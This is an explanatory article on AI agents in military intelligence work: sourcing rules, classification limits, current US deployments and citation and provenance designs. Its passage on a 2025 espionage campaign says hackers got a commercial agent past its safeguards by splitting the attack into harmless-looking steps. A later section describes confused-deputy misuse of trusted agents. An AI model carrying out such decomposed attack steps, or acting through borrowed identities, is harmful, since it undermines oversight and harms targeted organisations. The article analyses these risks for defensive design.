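# AI agents in military intelligence: attributing sources, verifying data and limiting access

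## How is an intelligence report made, and what does an AI agent add?

Military intelligence is the knowledge of adversaries and their surroundings that armed forces gather to help commanders make decisions. Staff collect information, interpret it and pass on the result, often as an intelligence report, which is a written assessment or summary for a commander or an official. Specialists have long done this work in stages, handing material from one desk to the next. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are now beginning to give several of those stages to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. An agent can search the collected material, summarise it and send the summary to the people who need it.

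AI agents are attractive partly because of the volume of data. *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025) describes sensor data that overwhelm the intelligence staffs of US Army divisions and corps in large-scale combat. But staff at the desks that an agent replaces also do checking, and each handover between desks gives somebody a chance to catch a mistake.

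### From a commander's question to a report

Staff call the sequence of stages the intelligence cycle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* (2023), the main British doctrine on the subject, follows NATO and lists four stages: direction, collection, processing and dissemination. It treats analysis as the second half of processing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that American joint doctrine divides the same work into six categories, the last of which is evaluation and feedback. In practice the stages overlap, and an analyst who finds a gap sends a new request to the collectors.

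Direction starts with the commander's questions, and the few that matter most to a decision become priority intelligence requirements. Staff break each requirement into parts that a collector could answer. In the British example, "where will the enemy attack from?" becomes a question about the enemy's ability to cross a river on the eastern flank. A requirements manager searches databases and asks other headquarters whether the answer already exists, then ranks what is left against the commander's priorities. American joint headquarters also require the operations directorate to approve the allocation of aircraft and other collection assets, although the intelligence directorate sets collection priorities, according to the Joint Staff J7's *Intelligence Operations* (2019), a paper of lessons from exercises and operations.

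Collection managers then choose how to collect the information. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and from emissions such as radar. Imagery intelligence comes from pictures and video taken from the ground, ships, aircraft or satellites. Human intelligence comes from people, and open-source intelligence from publicly available material, including social media. The manager weighs whether a source can deliver before the commander's deadline, what risks the task carries and whether it might expose the source. Staff are cautious with material from sources they do not control, such as the media, refugees or other countries' services, because someone may have planted it to deceive them.

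Processing turns collected material into something an analyst can use. Staff log each item with its origin, its classification and the time it became available, so that a reviewer can later reconstruct what a report was based on. Linguists translate intercepts, and imagery analysts identify the objects in a picture. Staff also judge how far to trust each item. In the NATO Intelligence Grading System, a letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the credibility of the information. Staff judge the two separately, so an improbable report from a usually reliable source gets B5. A grade of F6 means only that nobody can yet judge either, and the item may still be valuable. Staff must also watch for circular reporting, in which several offices repeat one report until it looks like independent confirmation.

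The analyst combines the items, explains what is happening and judges what may happen next. British defence analysts have to state probabilities in fixed terms, so "likely" always means roughly 55 to 75 per cent. Three checks before release establish whether the report fits the question and the reader, including the reader's clearance, whether the evidence supports the reasoning, and whether a reader can tell facts from assumptions and judgements. A colleague, a supervisor or an independent challenger can make these checks, but the doctrine also lets the analyst make them alone, depending on time and resources.

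To disseminate a report, intelligence staff decide who gets it, how much of it each reader needs and which accredited system will carry it. They must warn readers when the content is uncorroborated or when a deadline cut the processing short. The requirements manager tracks the request until the person who made it confirms receipt.

### Who may read what

A classification level reflects how much harm disclosure could do. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels: Confidential for information whose disclosure could damage national security, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order still defined these levels in August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

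The need-to-know rule narrows access further. Under the American order, a reader must be eligible for access, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for official work. An officer with a Top Secret clearance therefore has no general right to read Top Secret files.

Releasability determines which foreign governments may receive an item. Some American documents are marked NOFORN, meaning no foreigners may see them, while others are marked REL TO, followed by the countries that may receive them. Foreign disclosure officers handle these decisions in US headquarters. Joint Staff J7 urges headquarters staff to "write for release", drafting with allied readers in mind from the start.

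Originator control lets the agency that supplied the information keep a say over its use. In British doctrine, that agency makes the final decision on classification, and a commander considering whether to risk exposing a source must first take advice that includes the agency's view. A headquarters that wants to share the report more widely can use a tear-line, which separates the full report from a version below it with the sensitive detail removed.

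### What makes a program an agent

An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes an agent's main parts. The Australian Signals Directorate published this guidance in May 2026 with cyber-security agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

- The model is a language model, which reads text and produces text. It interprets the task and chooses the next step.
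- Tools are the other software that the agent can operate, such as a search engine, a database or a messaging system.
- Memory holds what the agent has found or done, within one task or from one task to the next.
- Permissions determine which data the tools can open and which actions they can carry out.

These parts work in a loop. The surrounding program gives the model the goal and a list of tools. The model outputs a request, such as searching a database for a unit's name. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model then outputs its next request. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer or takes a final action, such as sending a message.

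A plain chatbot has only the model. It answers from its training and whatever the user types or pastes in, and leaves the user to act on the answer. An officer who uses one to draft a summary still has to find the documents, decide which to paste in, read the result and put it into a message, all of which an agent can do.

Official advice on agents is recent. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (February 2026) quoted a US defence information centre that knew of no government guidance specific to them. The five countries' guidance of May advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. Using an agent to summarise Secret reports falls outside that advice, although the same document notes that agents increasingly operate in the defence sector.

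### One battery and four items

An invented case makes the difficulty concrete. An intelligence officer in an American brigade asks an agent for a daily summary on an enemy air-defence battery, a unit with a radar and several missile launchers that changes position often. The summary is to go to the brigade's staff and to an allied battalion serving under the brigade. The agent finds four items:

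- a signals report, Secret and closed to foreigners: the battery's radar transmitted at 04:10 this morning from somewhere near a river crossing;
- an imagery report, Secret and releasable to allies: yesterday afternoon three launchers stood under nets in an orchard beside that crossing;
- a social-media post from last night: a photograph of a launcher on a road, with nothing to show when or where someone took it;
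- a database entry: the battery's position is a quarry 12 kilometres to the west, with a date nine days ago.

Suppose the agent writes "The battery remains at the quarry and its radar was active at 04:10 today" and sends it to everyone on the list. The sentence is fluent, but only half of it is true. It puts allied helicopters at risk because a pilot might believe it and fly over the orchard.

### The checks that disappear

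In the ordinary cycle that sentence would have had to get past several people.

| Check | Who makes it in the cycle | What slips through when the agent does everything |
|---|---|---|
| Is the item current and credible? | Processing staff, who log and grade it | A nine-day-old position appears as today's |
| Do the sources agree? | Analyst | The imagery report contradicts the quarry, and nobody sees it |
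| Does the evidence support the wording? | Analyst, colleague or supervisor | "Remains" asserts a continuous presence that no item shows |
| May this reader have this content? | Intelligence staff and, in US headquarters, a foreign disclosure officer | The allied battalion learns of the intercepted radar signal |
| Did the report reach the reader and answer the question? | Requirements manager | The officer hears of a problem only if a reader complains |

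A chatbot could have written the same bad sentence, but the officer would have entered the four items and copied out the summary, and would have had a fair chance of noticing the date or the marking.

The agent should be compared with a human chain that also makes mistakes. The UK Ministry of Defence traces its emphasis on structured methods to intelligence failures and to the Butler and Chilcot inquiries, which dealt with Iraq and exposed the weakness of unaided judgement and of reasoning that nobody could inspect. Software may do some of the checking better than people. A program can compare the dates of all four items every time, and it can block a marked document from going to the wrong address, however tired the staff are. But somebody has to build those checks in, because a model that can write a good summary will not necessarily make them.

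Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen (2025) argue in *Emergent Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, that the traditional cycle is too slow for the present flow of data, and that collection, analysis and dissemination should run at the same time. People would move from collecting and processing material to overseeing AI systems and verifying their output. The three, a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists, write in their own names and concede that the plan depends on large technical advances. They do not explain how an officer would verify the output, though the case for agents depends largely on this. If checking the air-defence summary means finding and rereading all four items, the officer has saved little time and will be tempted to skip the check. Such oversight is realistic only if the system makes the evidence quick to inspect and blocks the worst errors before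 human review.

### What the system has to guarantee

That leads to four requirements. First, every statement in the summary must be traceable to its source. A citation beside "remains at the quarry" would let the officer open the database entry, see its date and spot the error within seconds.

The data must also be authoritative. An organisation can designate one entry as the official record of a given fact and name an owner to keep it current. The agent needs a way to check whether the quarry entry is an official record or a copy someone made for another purpose. Even an official record can be out of date, so the agent has to report that the entry conflicts with the newer imagery instead of choosing one without saying so.

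Every action must be attributable to a particular agent and to a person responsible for it. If the agent uses the officer's own account, the log will show that the officer opened the signals report and sent the message, and an investigator will be unable to tell the agent's actions from the officer's. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a related danger, in which an attacker could act through a trusted agent's identity and leave an audit log that looks legitimate. In the same guidance, they warn of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a user with few permissions persuades an agent with wide permissions to do something the user could not do directly.

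Finally, the agent must have separate limits on what it reads and what it forwards. Our officer may be entitled to see the signals report, and the officer's agent may need it to write a sound summary. The allied battalion is not entitled to see it, so the battalion's version must rest on the imagery report and other releasable material, and must not reveal the 04:10 transmission, even in paraphrase.

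Traceability can conflict with limits on forwarding. British doctrine recommends blending material from several sources, partly because this disguises where each piece came from and so may allow a lower marking and a wider readership. But a citation reveals the source again. If the allied battalion's copy attributes a statement to an American signals report, the battalion learns that the Americans intercepted the radar, even though it cannot open the report.

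## Where are armed forces and spy agencies already using agents?

American military staff have built AI agents in large numbers, but mostly for office work on unclassified networks. Most of the software used daily on intelligence material does only one or two of an agent's steps. Some programs find objects in images, others summarise documents, and one agency lets machines release finished products. Agents that would do all the steps on classified data exist mainly as trials and plans, although officials often describe them in the present tense.

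### In daily use

The largest known group of agents runs on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial AI models. It opened in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. Staff use it to build their own agents, with little programming, for tasks such as searching the US Code or answering questions about the law of armed conflict. In August 2026 the portal's models were approved for sensitive unclassified data. Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, reported in July that the Pentagon plans to move the portal to higher classification levels. Edwards also says the portal already has some capabilities at those levels, which is hard to reconcile with the August announcements.

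Counts of these agents vary widely. The best primary figure comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who testified to a House subcommittee in May 2026. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) reports that the platform had deployed over 60,000 agents and had 1.2 million users. By July, Stanley was reporting more than 100,000 agents and 1.7 million users. But Williams, in *Pentagon workers increasingly rely on autonomous AI agents*, had reported over 100,000 agents in the spring, perhaps because that count included agents that staff had created but never used. The highest figure, more than half a million, appeared in November in Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, which supplies a tool for building agents. Williams also reports an average of about 25,000 sessions a day, so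 most of the agents are probably not used on a given day.

Every US combatant command uses Maven Smart System for intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). These commands are the headquarters that direct American operations by region or function. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, brings data from many sources onto one screen and shows commanders satellite images with possible targets already marked. Stanley testified that it had over 50,000 users and had taken in new sources of signals intelligence. People make the final decision. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Stanley explaining that a commander identifies a target and clicks on a strike package.

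In the air campaign against Iran in early 2026, American forces used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to Stanley's remarks in Breaking Defense. Spending an hour checking the evidence for each target would have required about 14 people on duty at all times. Stanley did not say in the testimony how much checking took place. Public descriptions of Maven are mostly about image recognition and merging data, so its wide use is weak evidence about agents built on language models.

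The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery and makes maps, no longer uses people to make some of its products. Its director in June 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, described products that "no human hands" had touched and that went to readers as senior as the president, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. A label tells readers whether a machine examined the image and whether one sent out the product. Whitworth wanted readers to know this so they could ask further questions. He also said a human may need to double-check the machine's work in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, but he did not specify which products go out unchecked.

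Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, has emphasized analysts more. In her April testimony to Congress, *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement* (2026), she said that they use computer vision to detect objects automatically and can then sort, interpret and distribute intelligence faster. She did not mention reports without a human author. In May she promised that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). That wording would allow the agency to automatically release whatever it considers routine. The NGA's machine-made products need not involve an agent, since image recognition and a fixed template could produce them without a language model choosing any steps.

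Analysts who work with text have chatbots. According to ExecutiveBiz, the CIA built Osiris, which summarizes large amounts of open-source material, and all 18 American intelligence agencies use it. Analysts can ask it follow-up questions in a chat window. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) has its own language model, ChatDIA, on a top-secret network.

These tools would help with only parts of the work on the air-defence battery. Image recognition might mark the three launchers in the orchard, and Osiris might summarise the social-media post. The officer would still have to compare the four items, write the summary and decide who gets which version.

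### On trial

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggests it may be the first such report anywhere. That is true only if annotated images don't count as written reports, because the NGA had announced its machine-made products ten months earlier. Neither Semafor nor The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* gives the report's subject, sources or readers. It is also unclear whether anyone reviewed the text before release, or whether it went to readers at all. One such report shows that the CIA can automate the writing, but not that it does so routinely.

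The US Army has been more open about how it supervises its agents. Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's part of the military network and attacks opponents' networks, began building agents in April 2026. It started with a handful of roles, including exploitation analyst and data engineer, and later mapped out an entire team of agents for defending networks. For each task, staff ask whether an agent may do it alone or a person should check the result. In October its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said a human was still in the loop for all the work, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*. People check the agents' work every day and retrain the agents when necessary. Eubank expects to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable, but he did not say how well an agent must perform before the checks stop.

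Another Army team worked with personnel from the FBI, the Coast Guard and the military to build the Spot Report Agent, which helps to write reports. It supported the White House task force for the 2026 football World Cup. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that the agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. This gave officials more time to coordinate their response to events. Hetrick's figures do not show whether the 90 seconds included checking the report against its sources.

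### Announced: Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, its most ambitious plan for agents in intelligence. The agents are meant to scan defence intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds, according to the press release *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. (DOW stands for Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Stanley's office leads the project with the combatant commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The release names two contractors: Palantir, whose command software underlies Maven, and Lumbra, a newer company that supplies software for coordinating AI. MeriTalk reports that the first uses are to include predictive targeting.

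The release appears to describe the start of a development project in June 2026. It uses the word "launched", but it promises testing throughout development and fielding and names no headquarters already using the agents. In his May testimony, Stanley mentioned a related plan, in which his office and European Command are developing agents to support decisions and automate staff processes.

Officially, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets", and commanders make every decision. This limit covers only the last step. The agents still search the data and write up the options, so they largely determine what the commander sees. If an agent relied on the database entry for the air-defence battery, it could propose a strike on the quarry within seconds. The commander might give the required approval, and the missiles would hit a place the launchers had left. Human approval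 helps here only if the commander can see that the recorded position is nine days old and that newer imagery contradicts it.

The number of agents is also a problem. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites a Defense Department official who works on intelligence security but not on Agent Network. The official described great enthusiasm for letting people build their own agents, and said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge. The article paraphrases the official as saying that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

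A basic register of agents seems feasible. Spending ten minutes a year reviewing each of 100,000 agents would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly nine full-time staff. Such a review could establish who owns an agent and which data it can open, but not whether its latest summaries were right, which is what worried the official. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon wants Agent Network to offer agents through a common network so that units don't have to build stand-alone tools. That would leave fewer designs to test, but a fault in a shared agent would affect every headquarters that used it.

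### Other American plans

Ellis expects "AI co-workers" in all of the CIA's analytic platforms within two years, or by about April 2028. Analysts would still be responsible for each report, and the co-workers would help them draft assessments, verify findings and spot trends. Ellis says they will not do the analysts' thinking. Under his ten-year plan, officers would manage teams of agents, and AI would act as "an autonomous mission partner", according to ExecutiveBiz. He has not said publicly which of the agents' reports an officer would read before release.

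The DIA is turning ChatDIA from a chatbot into a system that can run agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption*, the DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, said in August 2026 that the agency was adopting the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI programs to other systems. The agents will start on legacy data and move to specific missions later. Kinney said the agency still had work to do on how agents should interact.

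The DIA also wants to automate the release of reports. According to ExecutiveBiz, Eric Miller, the agency's senior adviser on open-source intelligence, said AI would help sift tens of millions of pieces of data. He said the agency would then need another automated process to release more reports faster. Faster release also leaves the staff who check markings and recipients less time for each report, unless software takes over some of that checking.

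The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, already uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages. Analysts can then concentrate on the relevant fraction of millions of intercepts, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. In September 2026 the agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would do tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). The agency also planned a reorganisation with an AI mission centre, to begin in October and reach full capacity in January 2027 (Collins, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, 2026). NSA staff give final approval that AI systems comply with laws and regulations (GovCIO Media & Research, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*), but this does not establish who approves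 each summary a system produces.

A White House memorandum of June 2026 also told these agencies to adopt AI faster.

### Outside the United States

American officials discuss their programmes publicly, in testimony to Congress and at trade conferences. Armed forces that disclose less may be using agents just as widely.

NATO's use is the best documented among allies, and it relies on Maven, an American product. Maven was in use across Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, by January 2026, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. Semafor notes that MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, was using AI by 2024, but gives no detail to show whether agents were involved. Stanley's testimony describes a digital environment where American, NATO and European Union staff share data and coordinate training and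 security assistance for Ukraine, but it does not mention agents there.

The clearest foreign case of an agent collecting information is an espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in 2025. The company said hackers linked to China had used its agent Claude Code against 30 organisations, including government agencies. The hackers split the operation into steps that looked harmless, and the agent carried out thousands of requests, according to ExecutiveBiz. The campaign shows that a commercial agent can do part of a spy's work, but not that China's armed forces use agents in their own intelligence reporting.

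Brazil has a published design. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, describe a system for the country's navy, army and air force, which nobody has yet built. A coordinating agent would divide a request among specialised agents, each with access to only some data and tools. Permissions would depend on the kind of work:

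- Administrative agents would have the most freedom, but only to gather non-sensitive data and write reports.
- Strategic agents could read consolidated intelligence and produce analyses, leaving decisions to general officers and the defence ministry.
- Operational agents could propose courses of action, which the operational commander would have to approve.
- Tactical agents could read live sensor data but only issue alerts and suggestions.

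A person would have to approve any recommendation that would affect operational or weapon systems. An intelligence summary only informs people, so a false sentence about the quarry might spread without anyone approving it. The design addresses this risk by requiring each recommendation to come with a justification that a reader can trace to its sources. Braga and colleagues propose to measure the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence, how often people overrule the agents and how long approval takes. The American announcements contain no comparable list of tests.

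### Published results measure speed, not errors

Most of the results that officials have released concern time saved. Stanley testified that Maven and its companion data platform cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East fell from weeks to hours, presumably a different measurement. Whitworth (2025) said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that the delay in running image-recognition models at the NGA fell by 80 per cent in a year. None of these figures measures how often the output was wrong.

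The NGA comes closest to publishing accuracy results. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the agency's models meet or exceed human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no figures. Whitworth also reported 35 per cent fewer data-entry errors in a system that sorts maritime safety messages, but without the original error rate, readers cannot tell how common errors still are. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two image-analysis models under its own new scheme, but Whitworth gave no test scores for either.

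There is even less public evidence about the accuracy of written reports. Ellis did not publish an error rate for the CIA's machine-written report, and Stanley's testimony gives none for the agents on GenAI.mil. Agencies may have such figures but keep them secret, since an adversary could exploit a known weakness. They may also not have decided what counts as an error. An invented position is plainly an error, but "remains at the quarry" correctly copies an outdated entry, so a test that compared the sentence only with that entry would pass it. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said that CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output.

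## How should a machine-written report show its sources?

Analysts working out how to cite AI output can build on rules first issued in 2007 by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Under these rules, a reader should be able to find the source of a particular statement, judge how good that source is, and distinguish what it reported from what the analyst concluded, so a report needs more than a list of documents at the end.

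A language model can write a report that appears to meet these rules but doesn't. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes a generated assessment that uses phrases such as "we assess with moderate confidence" but gives readers no way to tell which source supports which sentence. If a person wrote the report, a reviewer can at least ask them where a claim came from.

### What went wrong before the Iraq war

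In October 2002 American agencies told policymakers with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons. They relied mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who described mobile factories for making them. Curveball talked to a foreign intelligence service, which passed on what he said but would not let the Americans question him. The DIA's human-intelligence branch distributed almost 100 of his reports without trying to find out whether he was telling the truth, because it considered that to be the analysts' job. He was lying, and the CIA formally withdrew his reports in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

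Three other informants had seemed to confirm the story. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it failed to recall his report, and analysts were using it again by July. According to an analyst's testimony in the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, Curveball's claims about biological weapons also "pushed" chemical-weapons experts to be more aggressive in their own judgements. An internal CIA review found several cases in which analysts thought multiple sources had confirmed a piece of information about Iraqi weapons, when all of it came from one source.

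Analysts often knew little about the people behind the reports. The CIA officers who ran informants had withheld even the informants' links to exile organisations, and in 2004 the agency ordered the officers to tell analysts more about sources' identities and motives, according to The New York Times. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that key judgements in the 2002 estimate were overstated or lacked support in the underlying reports (Kerr, 2004, *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES*). Congress then passed a law that made someone responsible for analytic standards. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) traces today's main American directive on analysis to that law.

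Endnotes could have exposed a judgement that went further than its source, but they would not have prevented all this on their own. A correct endnote to one of Curveball's reports would have led the reader to a document that did describe mobile factories.

### What the American rules require

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as Directive 203, sets nine rules of tradecraft for analysts. The first is to describe the quality and credibility of sources. Others require analysts to separate reported information from assumptions and judgements, and to acknowledge important evidence against their view. The sentence "The battery remains at the quarry" breaks all three rules, because it omits the entry's age and the newer imagery and presents an assumption as a fact. The directive also defines words for probability, such as "likely", which means 55 to 80 per cent. That range is slightly wider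 than the British one, so an agent that writes for both armies should state which scale it uses.

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, explains how to present the sources. It has three main devices:

- A source reference citation is a numbered endnote. Analysts must add one whenever the text names a source or a specific judgement depends on one. It gives the originator, the date, the classification and an identifier with which an authorised reader can retrieve the document. It should point to the most original source that has the information in usable form.
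- A source descriptor is a short account of what makes a source more or less credible, such as its access, its motives or the risk of deception. Analysts also need one when the information is much older than the document that contains it.
- A source summary statement assesses the sources as a group, including which of them matter most and which conflict. ODNI strongly encourages these statements but does not require them.

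The rule about age fits the quarry entry. If somebody exported the database this morning, an agent that cited only the export date would make the position look recent. The rule about original sources should stop an agent from citing yesterday's summary when it could cite the imagery report.

ODNI also tells analysts not to add references just to show how widely they searched. An agent that lists every document its search returned would break this rule, and the officer would have to hunt for the four that matter. For sources that may change or disappear, the agency must keep a record for at least a year. An agent should save the social-media photograph when it reads the post, because the owner could delete the post an hour later.

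The directive covers only the types of report that each agency designates, so a brigade's daily summary may fall outside it. In a crisis, or during time-sensitive or unit-level military operations, staff may send a report without full sourcing and reissue it within 30 days. This exception makes sense for a person who has no time to type endnotes, but an agent needs it much less because it can record its sources as it works.

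In December 2024 ODNI issued a standard for citing open-source material, commercial material and AI output. It replaced a non-public 2017 version, according to Federal News Network. Pangea Research explains that analysts who get data from a reseller should state who created the data, where it is stored and how it has been altered. They should also describe any AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge its contribution. For a language model this includes the version and the prompt, because a change to either can change the answer.

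A report should cite the documents behind it as well as describe the AI tool. Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example for generative AI, which names an invented platform and quotes a prompt asking for a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader learns what the analyst asked for, but not which articles the model read or whether its citations were correct. The battery summary should cite the signals and imagery reports directly and record the agent's role separately.

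### When readers must learn that AI was involved

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires intelligence agencies to tell recipients when data are "produced or substantially influenced by" the agencies' AI. It suggests a watermark as one way to do this. Agencies may omit the notice when operations, security or the protection of sources and methods prevent it.

The directive does not define "substantially influenced", and for agents the difficult case is search. An officer might write every word of the summary but see only the documents that an agent selected. If the agent missed the imagery report, it influenced the summary more than a program that polished the officer's prose would have. A notice that covers only machine-written text would not disclose the agent's role. Putting the same notice on every report would not help much either, because readers would soon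 stop looking at it. The NGA's labels are more useful because they distinguish a machine that examined an image from one that released the product.

A separate clause requires agencies to keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". The software must also carry forward the handling requirements of the data it analyses, where appropriate and feasible. When relevant, agencies must design AI so that their staff can follow Directives 203 and 206. These qualifications allow a system that stores only a list of the documents an agent opened, which would not show an officer where any one sentence came from.

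Directive 505 exempts some AI almost entirely. It does not cover the testing of products before purchase, and only its risk-management rules apply to free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. It also exempts AI that a parent department supplies to an intelligence agency, if the agency neither uses it for intelligence nor hosts it on intelligence networks. An agent from GenAI.mil that answers questions about leave would qualify for this exemption, but would lose it once an intelligence agency used it to summarise reports on air defences. ODNI can also withdraw a directive without a vote in Congress, and withdrew two unrelated ones this way in January 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*.

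### Three ways to attach a citation

None of these rules specifies how a programmer should produce the citations. Speed matters because, as The Cipher Brief points out, an analyst may get a result from a machine in seconds and then wait hours or days for coordination, approval or a check of the sourcing.

The simplest method is to have the model cite while it writes. The program gives each retrieved document a label, puts the documents into the model's input and tells the model to add the right label after each sentence. This takes one pass and little computation. But the model generates the labels the same way it generates the rest of the text, so it can wrongly put the imagery report's label after the sentence about the radar. Software can easily check that a label belongs to a real document, but checking that the document supports the sentence is a separate step.

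Another method adds citations after the text is written. A program splits the text into single statements, searches the collection for a match to each and uses a model to check whether the match supports the statement. It then flags or deletes unsupported statements. This also works on text that a person wrote. However, the program looks for agreement. Given "the battery is at the quarry", it would cite the database entry and stop searching. It has to look for contradictions as well, or it will make outdated claims look reliable by adding citations to them.

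In the strictest method, the program selects quotations before any writing starts. It confirms that each one appears word for word in its source and assigns one or more to each planned sentence. The model then writes each sentence from its assigned quotations alone, so the officer has to read only a line or two to check it.

Quotations also make it easier to separate facts from interpretation, which McMahon, an intelligence analyst for the US government, considers essential. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team reports that a suspect drove through stop lights and the wrong way down a one-way street. An AI tool should report those details, not just say that the suspect drove "evasively". If it suggests that the suspect was using counter-surveillance, it should cite a source on what such behaviour looks like.

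Selecting quotations first is slower, and the model can miss a connection between two documents if it never receives them together. The program may also fail to select the passage that matters, and the model can still distort a passage it was given, for example by turning "was at the quarry" into "remains at the quarry". For intelligence reports, a combination of methods is probably best. The agent would write factual sentences from quotations, and a separate program would then check each sentence and search for evidence against it. Judgements would cite the factual sentences they rest on, because no single quotation can support them.

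### A supporting source may not be the one the model used

A citation can be correct and still misrepresent where a sentence came from. Suppose the agent copies the battery's position at the quarry from yesterday's summary, which is in its memory. A citation program then finds the database entry and attaches it. The entry supports the statement, but the model never used it. If someone later withdraws yesterday's summary, the citations won't show that today's summary depends on it.

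The difference also matters for secrecy. The agent might write for the allied battalion that the battery "was active near the crossing early today" and cite the imagery report, which allies may read. A reviewer who checks quickly could approve this, since the imagery report does place launchers beside the crossing. But the information about activity this morning could only have come from the signals report.

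A checker can establish whether a document supports a sentence by comparing the two. Establishing whether the model used the document requires examining how the model produced the sentence. The program can log everything it gives the model, which provides a complete list of the documents the model could have drawn on, but the list usually includes many it didn't need. Engineers can also remove one document at a time, run the model again and see whether the sentence changes. With four documents, this takes five runs, including the original. The test can mislead when two documents contain the same claim, because removing either one leaves the sentence unchanged.

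Restricting the model's input in advance is a more reliable way to establish which documents it used than asking it afterwards, because its answer is only more generated text and may be wrong. If the model sees only releasable passages while it writes the allied version, it cannot have taken the 04:10 transmission from the signals report. It could still draw on its training data, but that would not contain this morning's intercept.

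### A provenance record as a graph

A report's provenance record, its stored history, works best as a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. In PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, three kinds of points represent items such as documents, activities such as searching or drafting, and the people or programs responsible. Arrows connect each item to the activity that produced it, each activity to the items it used, and each activity to the person or program that carried it out.

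For the air-defence summary, the record would show that the officer's request started a search, that the search returned four items and that a particular version of the model drafted the text from them. It would also show which prompt the model received and who approved the result. The arrows from each sentence would lead back like this:

| Statement in a corrected summary | What it rests on | Where that came from |
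|---|---|---|
| Three launchers stood in an orchard beside the crossing yesterday afternoon. | Imagery report | An image taken yesterday afternoon |
| The battery's radar transmitted at 04:10 today from somewhere near the crossing. | Signals report | An intercepted signal |
| A database entry from nine days ago places the battery at a quarry 12 kilometres to the west. | Database entry | Unknown until someone follows the entry's own record |
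| The battery has probably moved from the quarry to the crossing. | The three statements above | A judgement that the agent drafted and the officer approved |

The last row relies partly on the assumption that the three launchers in the imagery report belong to this battery. The imagery does not establish this, so the summary should state the assumption. The summary does not cite the social-media post because the post supports none of the statements, but the record still shows that the agent read it.

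Each version of a database entry needs its own point in the graph. Otherwise, when someone updates the entry from the new summary, the entry and the summary will each appear to be a source for the other. Agencies already have part of what they need to build such records, because ODNI publishes a specification for storing source citations as data. One of its purposes is to let collectors analyse how often analysts use their material.

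### Two reports, one informant

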